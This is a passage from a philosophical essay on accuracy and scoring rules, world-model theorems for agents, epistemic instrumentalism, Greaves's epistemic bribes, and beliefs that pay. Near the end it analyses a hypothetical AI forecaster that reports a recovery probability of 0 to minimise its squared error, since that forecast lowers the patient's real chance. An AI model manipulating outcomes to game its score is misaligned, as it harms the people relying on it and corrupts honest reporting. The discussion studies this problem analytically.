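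Equal weights give squared error. Weights of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which are greatest near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score, which is a penalty of −ln *p* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. Levinstein considers the claim that his house will burn down in the next year. The difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal when he buys insurance, and the logarithmic score reflects this. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no effect on anything he does. For rain, most of the weight belongs near 0.5, because people cancel picnics at roughly that probability.

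The philosopher Allan Gibbard used Schervish's theorem to argue that a pure love of truth does not explain why accuracy should matter in this way. Someone who loves truth wants high credences in truths and low credences in falsehoods, but that does not settle how much each improvement counts. They might score their credences by adding up each one's distance from the truth. Levinstein gives the example of an urn that contains a red, a green and a blue ball, one of which someone will draw at random. Whichever ball comes out, credences of 1/3 in each colour are a total distance of 4/3 from the truth, while credences of 0 in each are a total distance of only 1. This measure therefore implies that a lover of truth should be certain that the ball will not be red, green or blue.

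Gibbard proposes instead that credences have guidance value, the expected benefit of letting them guide one's choices. An agent with a credence of 0 in every colour would give away bets on red, green and blue for nothing, which nobody who has to act on their credences would want. By Schervish's theorem, guidance value over a wide enough range of decisions behaves like a strictly proper scoring rule. An agent that wanted only to act well would therefore care about accuracy in just the way the accuracy arguments require, even if it did not value truth for its own sake.

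Levinstein adds that the right scoring rule for an agent depends on the decisions it expects to face, and that the choice of rule affects what the agent should investigate. For example, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team won. She can find out who pitched, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result for certain. Under squared error, the first option is better, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.1875 against 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, the second is slightly better, at 0.55 against 0.56. Which option makes her beliefs more accurate therefore depends on what she will use them for.

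Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, object to a related argument that they trace to David Lewis and Gibbard. They accept its premise that an agent should adopt other credences if it expects them to be more accurate than its own, provided accuracy is judged by the agent's own measure. But this premise rules out only a combination of credences and measure, and the agent can change either. Someone who measures plain distance can comply by holding only extreme credences, so the argument doesn't require them to switch to a proper measure.

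Joyce's defence of strict propriety would close this gap, but it depends on the claim that any coherent credences could match objective chances an agent has learned. Blackwell and Drucker reply with the example of an agent that is certain both that a claim has a chance of 1 and that the claim is false. Its credences can be coherent, but it could not have got them by learning the chances. Guidance value closes the gap better because it gives a reason to change the measure rather than the credences. However, this reason applies only to agents with decisions to make, and it cannot show that credences should be coherent. Levinstein assumes that the agent is coherent and maximizes expected utility, and relies on Dutch books to defend coherence.

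Levinstein also assumes that the agent's credences don't affect the facts and that it takes no pleasure in holding them. A less obvious difficulty is working out which claim a choice is a bet on. Alice takes an umbrella if she thinks it will rain, so her choice looks like a bet on rain. But if she would leave the umbrella at home in a drizzle, she is really betting on heavy rain, and the weight should go to that claim instead. Levinstein has no general answer to how finely an agent should divide the possibilities, though he leans towards the finest division it can manage.

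Whether reaching goals requires accurate beliefs depends most on the range of decisions the agent may face. If the controller will only ever decide whether to stop this pump, the only threshold that matters is 0.2, and a probability of 4/13 is no better than 0.8 because both exceed it. A strictly proper rule requires the agent to treat almost any threshold as possible, which is a mild assumption about a person but not about a machine that does one job.

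### The good regulator theorem

A machine that does one job may not need beliefs at all. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, seem to deny this. In their theorem, a system's state and a regulator's response to it together determine an outcome, and the regulator's task is to make that outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible gives one fixed response to each state of the system.

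A regulator might respond to the same state in two different ways. If both responses lead to the same outcome, using both is needlessly complex. If they lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always using one of them. Conant and Ashby regard the resulting table, which pairs each state with one response, as a model of the system.

This is much weaker than the claim in their title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the table could assign the same response to every state. A valve that always stays shut would count as a model of the pipes if keeping it shut happened to work best. The table also predicts nothing, because it lists what to do in each state, not what would happen next. A predictable outcome also doesn't have to be a good one. A heating system that always keeps a house at exactly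 freezing point does as well by this standard as one that keeps it warm.

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated organisms and robots, have produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take these systems as a sign that the original good regulator theorem does not easily extend beyond its restricted setting. They prove instead that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. This result concerns how agents can be interpreted, and it applies even to those with no apparent model.

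In his 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth found a condition under which the best regulator does have to build a model. The regulator makes its observations first, can store only a limited summary of them, and learns afterwards which of many tasks it has to perform. If the tasks are varied enough, a summary that discards anything relevant to the system's state will sometimes lead to a worse choice, so the smallest adequate summary is equivalent to the credences that the observations support. As in Schervish's theorem, accuracy is necessary because the agent could face many different decisions.

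### World models in capable agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a theorem about agents that pursue long-term goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Their theorem rests on the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
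- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and always sees the current state.
- Given a goal and its history so far, the agent always chooses the same action.
- For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

Goals can be sequences, such as reaching one state and then another, or alternatives, where achieving either of two sequences is enough. Alternatives make it possible to extract the model. Suppose a worn pump restarts with a probability of 0.3 each time the agent presses a button, and an observer who can only watch the agent wants to find this probability. The observer has the agent press the button ten times and gives it a choice of two goals, that at most *r* presses work or that more than *r* do. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If *r* is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance of success, so an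 ideal agent chooses it. If *r* is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so the agent switches. The observer tries every value of *r* and learns from where the agent switches that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More presses narrow the range.

An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, but its competence limits how far off it can be. For a transition with true probability *P*, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

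√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* at 0.3 and *δ* at 0.1, the bound is 0.23 for goals of 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. But if *P* is 0.001, the bound for 100 steps is about 0.005, nearly five times *P*, so an agent can be competent at such goals and still be badly wrong about how often a rare event happens.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption. The extracted models still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, and their average error fell at about the rate the theorem gives for the maximum error.

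The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach with its next action while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. Similarly, a controller that decides only whether to stop one pump needs to know only whether its credence should be above or below 0.2.

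Even for agents with long-term goals, the theorem shows only that their choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem does not show that an agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

### Replies from 2026

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot always see the current state, as long as *δ* is below one half. It follows that an agent must encode the probabilities of moving between states even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. After its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible on the test goals by moving at random until enough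 trials have occurred. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

This makes the original result less surprising. The test goals are in effect questions about probabilities, so an agent that reliably answers them well must contain information about those probabilities. This doesn't establish whether achieving ordinary goals requires the same information.

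Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average, and works directly with bets. If an agent simply bets on whether an event will occur, its best bet shows only whether the event's probability is above or below one half. An event with a probability of 0.6 and one with a probability of 0.9 call for the same bet. To tell them apart, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then varies that chance. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the proportion in which the agent prefers the event is an estimate of the event's probability. The mean squared error of these estimates is at most

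2 × average regret + 1/(4*K*²),

where regret is the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible success rate. For an agent with no regret and ten lotteries, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05. This is the earlier derivation run backwards. Acting on an inaccurate credence is costly across many thresholds, so an agent that does well across them must be acting as if its credence were accurate.

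Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue against the assumption that an agent is equally reliable at every goal. They consider agents that always choose the same action given the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate *δ* below 1, there is some sufficiently long goal on which it exceeds that rate. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds, because it assumes competence only on goals up to a fixed length. But one weak spot can invalidate a guarantee about the whole model, even if the agent never relies on that spot. For example, an agent buying something on a shopping website mostly needs to know what happens at a few crucial steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, and it can complete the purchase with a completely wrong model of the rest.

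Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For a transition probability of 0.3, a failure rate of 10% and goals of 100 steps, this lowers the bound on the error from 0.07 to 0.03. However, their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify an agent's model only where the tester already knows that probability.

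### Models of what matters for reward

An agent may do better to leave out parts of the world that do not affect its success. DeepMind's MuZero, presented in 2019, learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level with an internal model that did not have to reproduce the board. Its designers trained the model to predict only rewards, the value of each position and which move to play. Two models that give the same rewards and values for every course of action under consideration are equally good for choosing among those actions, even if one describes the world much more accurately.

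The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict the effects of actions. According to the paper, different models can represent different parts of the world, in more or less detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) gives an exact condition for when an agent with two actions has an unavoidable expected loss from not knowing the state of the world. Some of the states that its observations leave open must favour one action, and some must favour the other. For example, suppose a controller can either stop a pump or keep it running, and knows that the pump has either a worn bearing or a leaking seal. It should stop the pump in both cases, so not knowing which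 fault is present does no harm. If the pump might also be sound, and so should keep running, the uncertainty would cause an expected loss.

These results do not conflict with those of Richens and colleagues, because they concern different sets of goals. Richens and colleagues use goals that test every transition, so every part of the environment is relevant. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations its goals never test. But if an agent's memory does not distinguish between two histories, and the right bets after them differ by a clear margin, the agent must do badly after at least one of them.

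An agent that keeps only the information that matters for its current reward may do worse if the reward changes. Suppose that 60% of a pump's faults are worn bearings and 40% are leaking seals, and that the controller has recorded both as "faulty". This does not harm its decisions to stop the pump. But if its operator then asks it to order replacement parts for past faults, the best it can do is order bearings every time, and it will be wrong in 40% of cases. Recording the type of fault would not have helped the controller until that request.

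## Whether epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality

An agent that faces many kinds of decisions has a practical reason to want accurate beliefs. Some philosophers go further and claim that epistemic rationality is instrumental rationality in pursuit of one particular goal, believing what is true. If they are right, weighing evidence well and shopping well use the same skill for different goals.

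### Truth as the goal

The philosopher W. V. Quine called the study of how people ought to form beliefs "the technology of truth-seeking" and classed it as a branch of engineering. Once someone has decided how much weight a bridge must carry, which designs will hold is a factual question. Quine thought that which ways of forming beliefs work is also a factual question, once the goal is truth or, more cautiously, successful prediction. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, likewise read the rules of scientific method as conditional advice. "Use a control group" is short for "if you want to know whether a drug works, use a control group", and people can learn from experience whether the advice is good.

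Richard Foley stated the goal most exactly, as "now to believe those propositions that are true" and now not to believe those that are false. An agent has to weigh these two aims, because it could achieve the first alone by believing everything and the second alone by believing nothing. Suppose a true belief is worth *R*, a false one is worth −*W*, and having no belief is worth 0. Believing a claim then has a positive expected value when the agent's credence in it is above *W* ÷ (*R* + *W*), which has the same form as the threshold for stopping the pump. If an error is four times as bad as a true belief is good, the agent should believe a claim only when its credence in it is above 0.8.

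Foley's word "now" excludes trading a false belief today for true beliefs later. A scientist might persuade herself of a sponsor's false doctrine to win a grant, and the research might bring her hundreds of true beliefs. If the goal were to have as many true beliefs as possible over a lifetime, adopting the doctrine would be epistemically rational. The goal Foley describes concerns only what she believes now, so it gives her no reason to adopt the doctrine.

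The view that epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality is called epistemic instrumentalism. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* discusses two of its main attractions. The first is that it would fit "ought" into a scientific picture of the world. Jaegwon Kim had objected that science can describe how people form beliefs but not how they should form them. Quine answered that scientists can find out which methods lead to truth, and that there is nothing more to say about how people should form beliefs. The second attraction is Christopher Cowie's argument from coincidence. Following the evidence is extremely useful. Anyone who thinks that evidence also has an authority unconnected with this usefulness has to explain why the two happen to favour the same beliefs, which an instrumentalist does not have to do.

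### Kelly's objection

Thomas Kelly (2003), in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*, gave the objection that has dominated the debate since. It has four steps:

1. If a reason is instrumental, someone who has no goal that it serves does not have that reason. A person with no wish to see Alaska has no reason to look for a ship.
2. Many people do not care at all whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and knowing would not help them with anything they do care about.
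3. If one of these people happens to come across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, that person has a strong reason to believe it.
4. That reason does not depend on the person's goals, so it is not instrumental.

Some people would even prefer not to know something. Côté-Bouchard, adapting another of Kelly's cases, describes Max, who has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch the repeat tonight. A colleague comes in shouting that a certain character dies. Max really did not want to know this, yet he has as much reason to believe it as someone who was eager to find out.

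The third step is the most open to dispute. Adam Leite replied to Kelly that evidence alone gives nobody a reason to form a belief, since on countless subjects forming one would be pointless. He is right that nobody is at fault for having no opinion about Russell's handedness. But if the indifferent person looks at the evidence and concludes that Russell was right-handed, they have plainly made a mistake in reasoning, and not caring about Russell is no defence. Kelly's argument needs only this point. Kelly also pointed out that, on Leite's view, it should not be odd to say "I have overwhelming evidence that this is true, but no reason to think that it is", yet this sounds close to a contradiction.

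### Useful truths and useful policies

Instrumentalists have usually replied by looking for a goal that Kelly overlooked. One possibility is the goal of having true beliefs, which perhaps everyone shares, whatever else they want. But people who want true beliefs ordinarily want them on subjects that matter to them, and few aim to believe every truth. A better version of the reply is that any fact might bear on some later decision, so everyone has some reason to get every fact right.

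This does give the person who is indifferent to Russell a reason to believe, but the strength of that reason doesn't match the strength of the evidence. A second letter in which Russell mentions his left hand would strengthen the reason to believe that he was left-handed without making the fact any more useful. And for Max, the small chance that knowing the plot will one day be useful hardly makes up for a spoiled evening.

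Another reply is about policies rather than single beliefs. Leite and Hilary Kornblith have suggested that a person should follow the evidence everywhere because doing so serves their goals over a lifetime, even though it brings nothing in some cases. The proposal resembles rule utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it follows rules that generally produce the most happiness. It explains well why people should train themselves and their children to respect evidence, but less well why someone should follow the evidence when they know that this case is an exception and that they can ignore the evidence without weakening the habit.

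Côté-Bouchard shows that these replies, even if they work, defend only part of what instrumentalists tend to claim. One claim is that epistemic rationality consists in taking the means to one's epistemic ends. Another is that people should care about its requirements because meeting them serves their ends. Either claim can be true without the other. Someone might hold that epistemic rationality consists in taking the means to true belief, but that people ought to be epistemically rational because God commands it. Someone else might hold that epistemic rationality is a duty to follow the evidence, defined without reference to ends, and that people have reason to do this duty only because it helps them get what they want.

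The appeals to usefulness and to policy both explain why people should care. Neither shows that a person with no interest in Russell is *epistemically* irrational to disregard the evidence, because practical ends such as money and comfort do not make a requirement epistemic. The two attractions of instrumentalism are limited in the same way. For example, the coincidence that worries Cowie concerns where evidence gets its authority. Any account that derives this authority from usefulness would remove the coincidence, whatever epistemic rationality requires. Côté-Bouchard adds that even the claim about authority rests on an assumption that instrumentalists seldom defend: that merely having an end gives a person a genuine reason to pursue it. Hume's followers and Parfit disagree about this same assumption.

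### Reasons relative to a goal nobody need have

Brössel, Eder and Huber (2013), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, defend an instrumental account of epistemic rationality by rejecting Kelly's first step. They compare evidence with financial reasons. There is a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket if buying it raises one's expected wealth, whether or not one wants to be rich. Someone who gives money away irretrievably is not financially rational, but nobody concludes that financial rationality has nothing to do with means and ends. Similarly, on their view, a belief is epistemically rational if the agent would have reason to hold it given the goal of believing the truth on that subject, even if the agent doesn't have that goal.

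On this account, the person who doesn't care about Russell still has an epistemic reason to believe that Russell was left-handed. The sentence about overwhelming evidence sounds odd because truth is the default goal of belief, as it is of assertion, and listeners assume this goal unless told otherwise. Brössel and colleagues accept that when the default fails, a person can be epistemically irrational but rational judged by all his goals. An example is a man who has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful but loves her so much that believing her faithful best serves his actual goals, and who manages to believe it.

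This is a good answer to Kelly, but its drawback is that it makes epistemic rationality one of endlessly many standards of the same kind, since every goal has a corresponding rationality. An agent can be more or less rational relative to the goal of believing falsehoods, for example. Explaining why the standard tied to truth deserves so much more attention than the rest requires an appeal to usefulness or to the value of truth itself.

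Their means-end justification also has a gap. They define how far an agent's evidence supports a claim as the agent's own credence in the claim given that evidence, provided its credences obey the probability rules, and rely on the accuracy argument for obeying those rules. But the controller that reads its sensor backwards obeys them too, so by this definition it has not misjudged its evidence. An instrumentalist who wants to say that it has must show that further requirements, such as matching credences to known chances, also serve accuracy. Pettigrew has offered arguments of this kind.

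### Epistemic bribes

If accuracy is the goal and an agent's credences are the means, then even an absurd credence should count as a means if it brings about enough accuracy elsewhere. Hilary Greaves (2013) devised a case in *Epistemic Decision Theory* to show how bad this result can look.

Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps. She can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a nearby summerhouse. If *x* is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − *x*/2 of coming out to play. Emily knows all this and has to settle on a credence about each of the eleven children.

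If she believes her eyes, *x* is 1 and each of the others will come out with a chance of 0.5. The best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 in each, for a squared error of 0.25 apiece and 2.5 in all. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, *x* is 0 and all ten are sure to come out. She can then be certain of each of them and be right, so her only error is the 1 that she gets for the child on the grass. For any *x*, if her other credences match the chances, her expected total is

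(1 − *x*)² + 10(*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) = 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*².

This keeps rising from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, so believing her eyes gives her the worst expected score of all these options. With *n* children in the summerhouse, the total is 1 at *x* = 0 and *n*/4 at *x* = 1, so taking the bribe gives her a better score whenever there are five or more. Foley's "now" doesn't rule out the bribe, because Emily holds all eleven credences at the same time.

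Most people feel that Emily would be irrational to deny what she can see. Selim Berker concludes from this that such trades are never allowed. He argues that how good a belief is epistemically does not depend on how it affects the accuracy of other beliefs. But Joyce and Weatherson (2019) point out in *Accuracy and the Imps* that this rules out too much. When someone with credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain raises both to 0.5 to lower the total error, the credence in whichever claim is false becomes less accurate. A ban on making one credence less accurate to improve the total would therefore rule out the accuracy argument for the probability rules as well as Emily's trade.

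Their own solution is that Greaves scored the wrong claims. Anyone with credences about eleven children also has credences in claims about combinations of them, such as "the child on the grass is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out". Emily's honest credence in that claim is 0.5. If she takes the bribe, her credence in it falls to 0, even though the claim is true.

Weather forecasts show why combinations of outcomes matter, even in cases without mind-reading children. Ankita expects one storm this week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan gives no chance of a storm on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Meteorologists often score each day separately, which gives Bojan a total error of 1 and Ankita 1.125, although she foresaw the storm and he did not. If the scorer instead uses three possibilities (a storm on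 Wednesday, a storm on Thursday and no storm), Ankita's error is still 1.125 but Bojan's is 2.

For Emily there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete possibilities, each specifying where all eleven children are. Every combination of claims about the children is true in some of these possibilities and false in the others. Joyce and Weatherson prove that, for coherent credences, the average error over all such combinations is a fixed multiple of the error over the complete possibilities.

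| What the score covers | Emily believes her eyes | Emily takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven separate claims (total) | 2.5 | 1 |
| The 2,048 complete possibilities (total) | 0.999 | 2 |
| All combinations of the claims (average) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Taking the bribe makes her slightly more than twice as inaccurate. Her average error becomes 0.5, the worst a coherent agent can get, because she is certain of one exact arrangement of the children and it is the wrong one. The result holds for a wide class of proper scoring rules, however many children are added.

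The paper's argument shows only that Emily should not become certain of a fully specific falsehood. She might still benefit from believing a smaller falsehood. In the paper's example, someone has credences of 0.9 in one claim and 0.5 in another, both matching the chances, and learns that if she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the second claim will become certain. She gains accuracy by raising it, even when the score covers all combinations of the claims.

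The garden example itself includes a bribe of this kind. Suppose Emily lowers her credence that there is a child on the grass to 0.4. Each of the other children then has a 0.8 chance of coming out, and she sets her credence for each of them to 0.8. Her expected error over the complete possibilities is 0.994, slightly less than the 0.999 she gets by believing what she sees. The gain is tiny, but having a credence of 0.4 that there is a child when one is standing in front of her is almost as absurd as denying that the child is there. Broader scoring therefore removes the most dramatic bribe but doesn't explain what is wrong with bribes.

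Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, try to explain how evaluating beliefs differs from evaluating actions, starting from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Actions are good when they make the world fit what the agent wants, whereas beliefs are good when they fit the world, and causing the world to change doesn't make them any better.

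"Should Emily take the bribe?" therefore combines two questions. We judge the act of taking steps to acquire a set of credences by its effects, but we judge the state of having them by how well they fit the world as it then is. On their account, an agent is epistemically irrational if, given its evidence, it ought to regard some other set of credences as more accurate than its own. Once Emily has taken the bribe, she knows that all eleven children are there, so she ought to regard a credence of 1 in each child's being there as more accurate than her own credences. She can't get those credences, because raising her credence in the child on the grass would make the others less likely to come out, but this doesn't change how well her present credences fit the world.

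Konek and Levinstein concede that if accuracy is all Emily wants, taking the bribe is the best thing she can do, but they insist that this is a practical verdict. Failing to build the Large Hadron Collider would also have left people with less accurate beliefs, yet nobody would call that failure epistemically irrational. They add that broader scoring cannot rule out bribes in general, since for any measure of accuracy someone can construct a case in which taking a bribe improves the score.

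The explanation is convincing, but it gives up the reduction in the form that Quine and Foley proposed. If Emily's end is accuracy, taking the bribe is instrumentally rational but leaves her epistemically irrational. Accuracy can still be what makes credences good and can explain why agents should obey the probability rules. Joyce and Weatherson similarly distinguish credences that *are* accurate from credences that *cause* accuracy. They all reject the idea that a rational believer selects beliefs for their results, even when the results are more true beliefs.

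### Beliefs that pay

Beliefs can also improve a person's health, courage or comfort. A grieving mother may be better off believing that her dead son was a good person, and a patient who expects to recover may recover faster. The classic dispute about such beliefs is between the mathematician W. K. Clifford and the philosopher and psychologist William James.

Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is sound but talks himself out of his doubts, and the ship sinks. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe something on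 insufficient evidence.

James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that this rule expresses only the aim of avoiding error, one of the two aims that Foley would later combine, and that somebody who fears error above all will miss many truths. James thought that people may let their hopes decide a question when the evidence cannot settle it and the choice is live, momentous and impossible to put off. He was thinking mainly of religion, but he also gave everyday cases in which believing something helps make it true. A person who assumes that others will like him acts in ways that make them like him. Elsewhere James described a climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap and is more likely to make it if he believes he can.

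The shipowner's confidence had no effect on his ship's timbers, but in Greaves's version of the leap, as in the yoga teacher's handstand, confidence affects the outcome. Bob's chance of clearing a chasm equals his credence that he will clear it. He can be fully confident without going against his evidence, because once he is confident, the evidence supports his confidence.

A patient's confidence may fall between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her chance of recovery is 0.2 plus half her credence that she will recover.

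| Her credence in recovery | Her chance of recovery | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

The patient's evidence, her health and the goal of accuracy each favour a different credence that she will recover. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.4, because only that credence matches the chance of recovery it produces. Complete confidence would be best for her health, but it is more than her evidence warrants, even after allowing for its effect on her chances. If accuracy were her only goal, she would do best to be certain that she will stay ill, because a patient who is certain of that is usually right.

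Philosophers have given three main answers to what such a patient ought to believe. Evidentialists say 0.4. They hold that the benefits of a belief are reasons to *get oneself to have* it, for example by seeing a hypnotist, but not reasons to believe it. They point out that people cannot respond to such benefits directly. Most people offered a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even would want to believe it but be unable to. This inability supports evidentialism less than it seems to, because people can have excellent reasons to be asleep even though they cannot fall asleep at will.

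Pragmatists say that the benefits of a belief count as reasons to hold it and can outweigh the evidence. Susanna Rinard, in *No Exception for Belief* (2017), argues that the question of what to believe should be settled by the same considerations as any other question about how to live. On her view, the patient ought to be confident if that is best overall, and there is no separate requirement of epistemic rationality for her to override.

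On Richard Feldman's (2000) view, the patient ought epistemically to have a credence of 0.4 and ought practically to have a credence of 1. The question of what she ought to believe overall has no meaning, because there is no scale on which to weigh one "ought" against the other. Feldman compared the epistemic "ought" to those that come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, and people, who cannot help being believers, ought to form beliefs well.

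Feldman's view seems hardest to accept when the practical stakes far outweigh the epistemic ones. If raising a credence from 0.40 to 0.41 would save the patient's life, it would be strange to say that there was no answer to which credence she ought to have. One reply is that she obviously ought to do whatever will raise her credence, but this is a verdict about an act, not about the resulting state, and a credence of 0.41 is no better supported than before. Rinard would answer that once everyone agrees on what the patient should do, nothing important is left to disagree about. That may be true for the patient, but it still matters to anyone who relies on her forecasts that her credence is now a worse guide to her chances.

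### Believing and acting as if

An agent can often get the benefit of a belief without holding it. When the controller stops the pump after an alarm, it acts as if the pump were faulty even though it estimates that the pump is probably sound. A defence lawyer can argue in court that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Philosophers such as L. Jonathan Cohen call this accepting a claim, or treating it as a premise for some purpose. Unlike belief, acceptance is up to the agent and can change from one task to the next.

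If an agent can accept a claim without believing it, caution and loyalty rarely give it a reason to believe anything against the evidence. An agent that fears a fault does not need to inflate its credence that the fault exists, because its decision threshold already reflects the danger. Inflating the credence as well would count the danger twice.

The cases of the leap and the sickbed are harder, because the benefit comes from the confidence itself. Bob will not steady his legs merely by taking it as a premise that he will succeed. Even so, the benefit may not require a false belief. *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk et al., 2010) reports a trial in which 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome received either no treatment or pills openly described as inert. After three weeks, 59% of those who took the pills reported adequate relief, against 35% of the others. The patients had also been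 told that placebos often help, so some of the effect may have come from expecting to get better, but they did not have to believe that the pills contained a drug.

### Norms of inquiry and norms of belief

Inquiry has a goal, so instrumental rationality applies to it. Jane Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that the demands of inquiry can conflict with the usual norms of belief. ("Zetetic" comes from the Greek word for seeking.) Someone who wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has might spend an hour across the street counting them. Meanwhile she has excellent evidence about the traffic, the weather and the people walking past, and the usual norms permit her to believe what it supports. But she would lose count if she stopped to draw these conclusions. Anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to answering it, so while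 she is counting she ought not to draw them.

Friedman thinks that the conflict is real and that philosophers may have to revise the familiar norms of belief. A more cautious response is that the norm of belief merely permits an inquirer to believe what her evidence supports. Her evidence about a passer-by can make a certain belief reasonable even though her project makes it a bad idea to think about the passer-by at all. The norm would conflict with her project only if it required her to draw every conclusion that her evidence supports, and no real agent could do that.

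This response distinguishes fairly clearly between gathering evidence and forming beliefs from it. An agent chooses which questions to ask, where to look and when to pay attention, and its goals determine how good those choices are. It can even have instrumental reasons to refuse free evidence. But what the evidence supports does not vary with the agent's goals in this way. Max would have been rational to put his fingers in his ears before his colleague spoke, but not to hear the news and still believe that the character survives.

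The division also explains much of what Clifford's shipowner did wrong. He could have had the ship inspected, and with so many lives at stake, that information would have been extremely valuable. Part of his failure was the bad decision not to investigate, which an account of belief and evidence alone would leave out.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Emily's garden is a fanciful example, but many ordinary forecasts also affect what they predict. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. In such cases the evidence does not always single out one credence. Konek and Levinstein apply their account to three of Greaves's cases and a variant.

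| Case | Chance of the event, given credence *x* in it | Credences that match the chance | Credences with the lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | *x* | All | 0 and 1 |
| Alice's promotion | 1 − *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice's promotion, with a stricter boss | 1 if *x* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None | 0.5, or just below it |

Alice's boss is insecure and prefers to promote people who don't expect it. In the ordinary version of the case, she can be epistemically rational only if her credence that she will be promoted is 0.5. In another version, with a stricter boss, she knows that whatever credence she has, another would be more accurate, so Konek and Levinstein conclude that she cannot be epistemically rational at all. They don't regard this as a fault in their account. They describe a similar trap for practical rationality, in which a woman has two buttons whose payoffs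 depend on her preferences, so that the one she likes less always pays more.

(The garden is missing from the table because the event that Emily's credence influences is not the one it is about.)

These cases are mostly curiosities for people, since few can pick their credences at will. But a program that issues forecasts can report any number, and its designers usually train it to get good scores. Suppose the patient reads an AI system's forecast of her recovery and adopts it as her own credence. If the system chooses its forecast to minimize expected squared error, taking into account its effect on her, it will report a probability of 0. She then has a 20% chance of recovering, whereas a forecast of 0.4 would have given her a 40% chance. Proper scoring rules such as squared error reward honesty only if the forecast does not influence the outcome.

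Whether a system would exploit its influence depends on how it learns. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish a predictor that is optimal, given all the effects of its predictions, from one that is stable, meaning the best predictor of the data its own use produces. For the patient, 0 is optimal and 0.4 is stable. They show that retraining on new data leads to a stable predictor if the predictions influence the data weakly enough. If a system began by telling every such patient that she was certain to recover, 70% would recover. If it then forecast 0.7, 55% would recover, and its forecasts would continue through 0.55 and 0.475 towards 0.4. The influence is too strong for this in the case of Alice's promotion, where a forecast of 0.9 would lead to a forecast of 0.1, then to 0.9 again, and so on without end.

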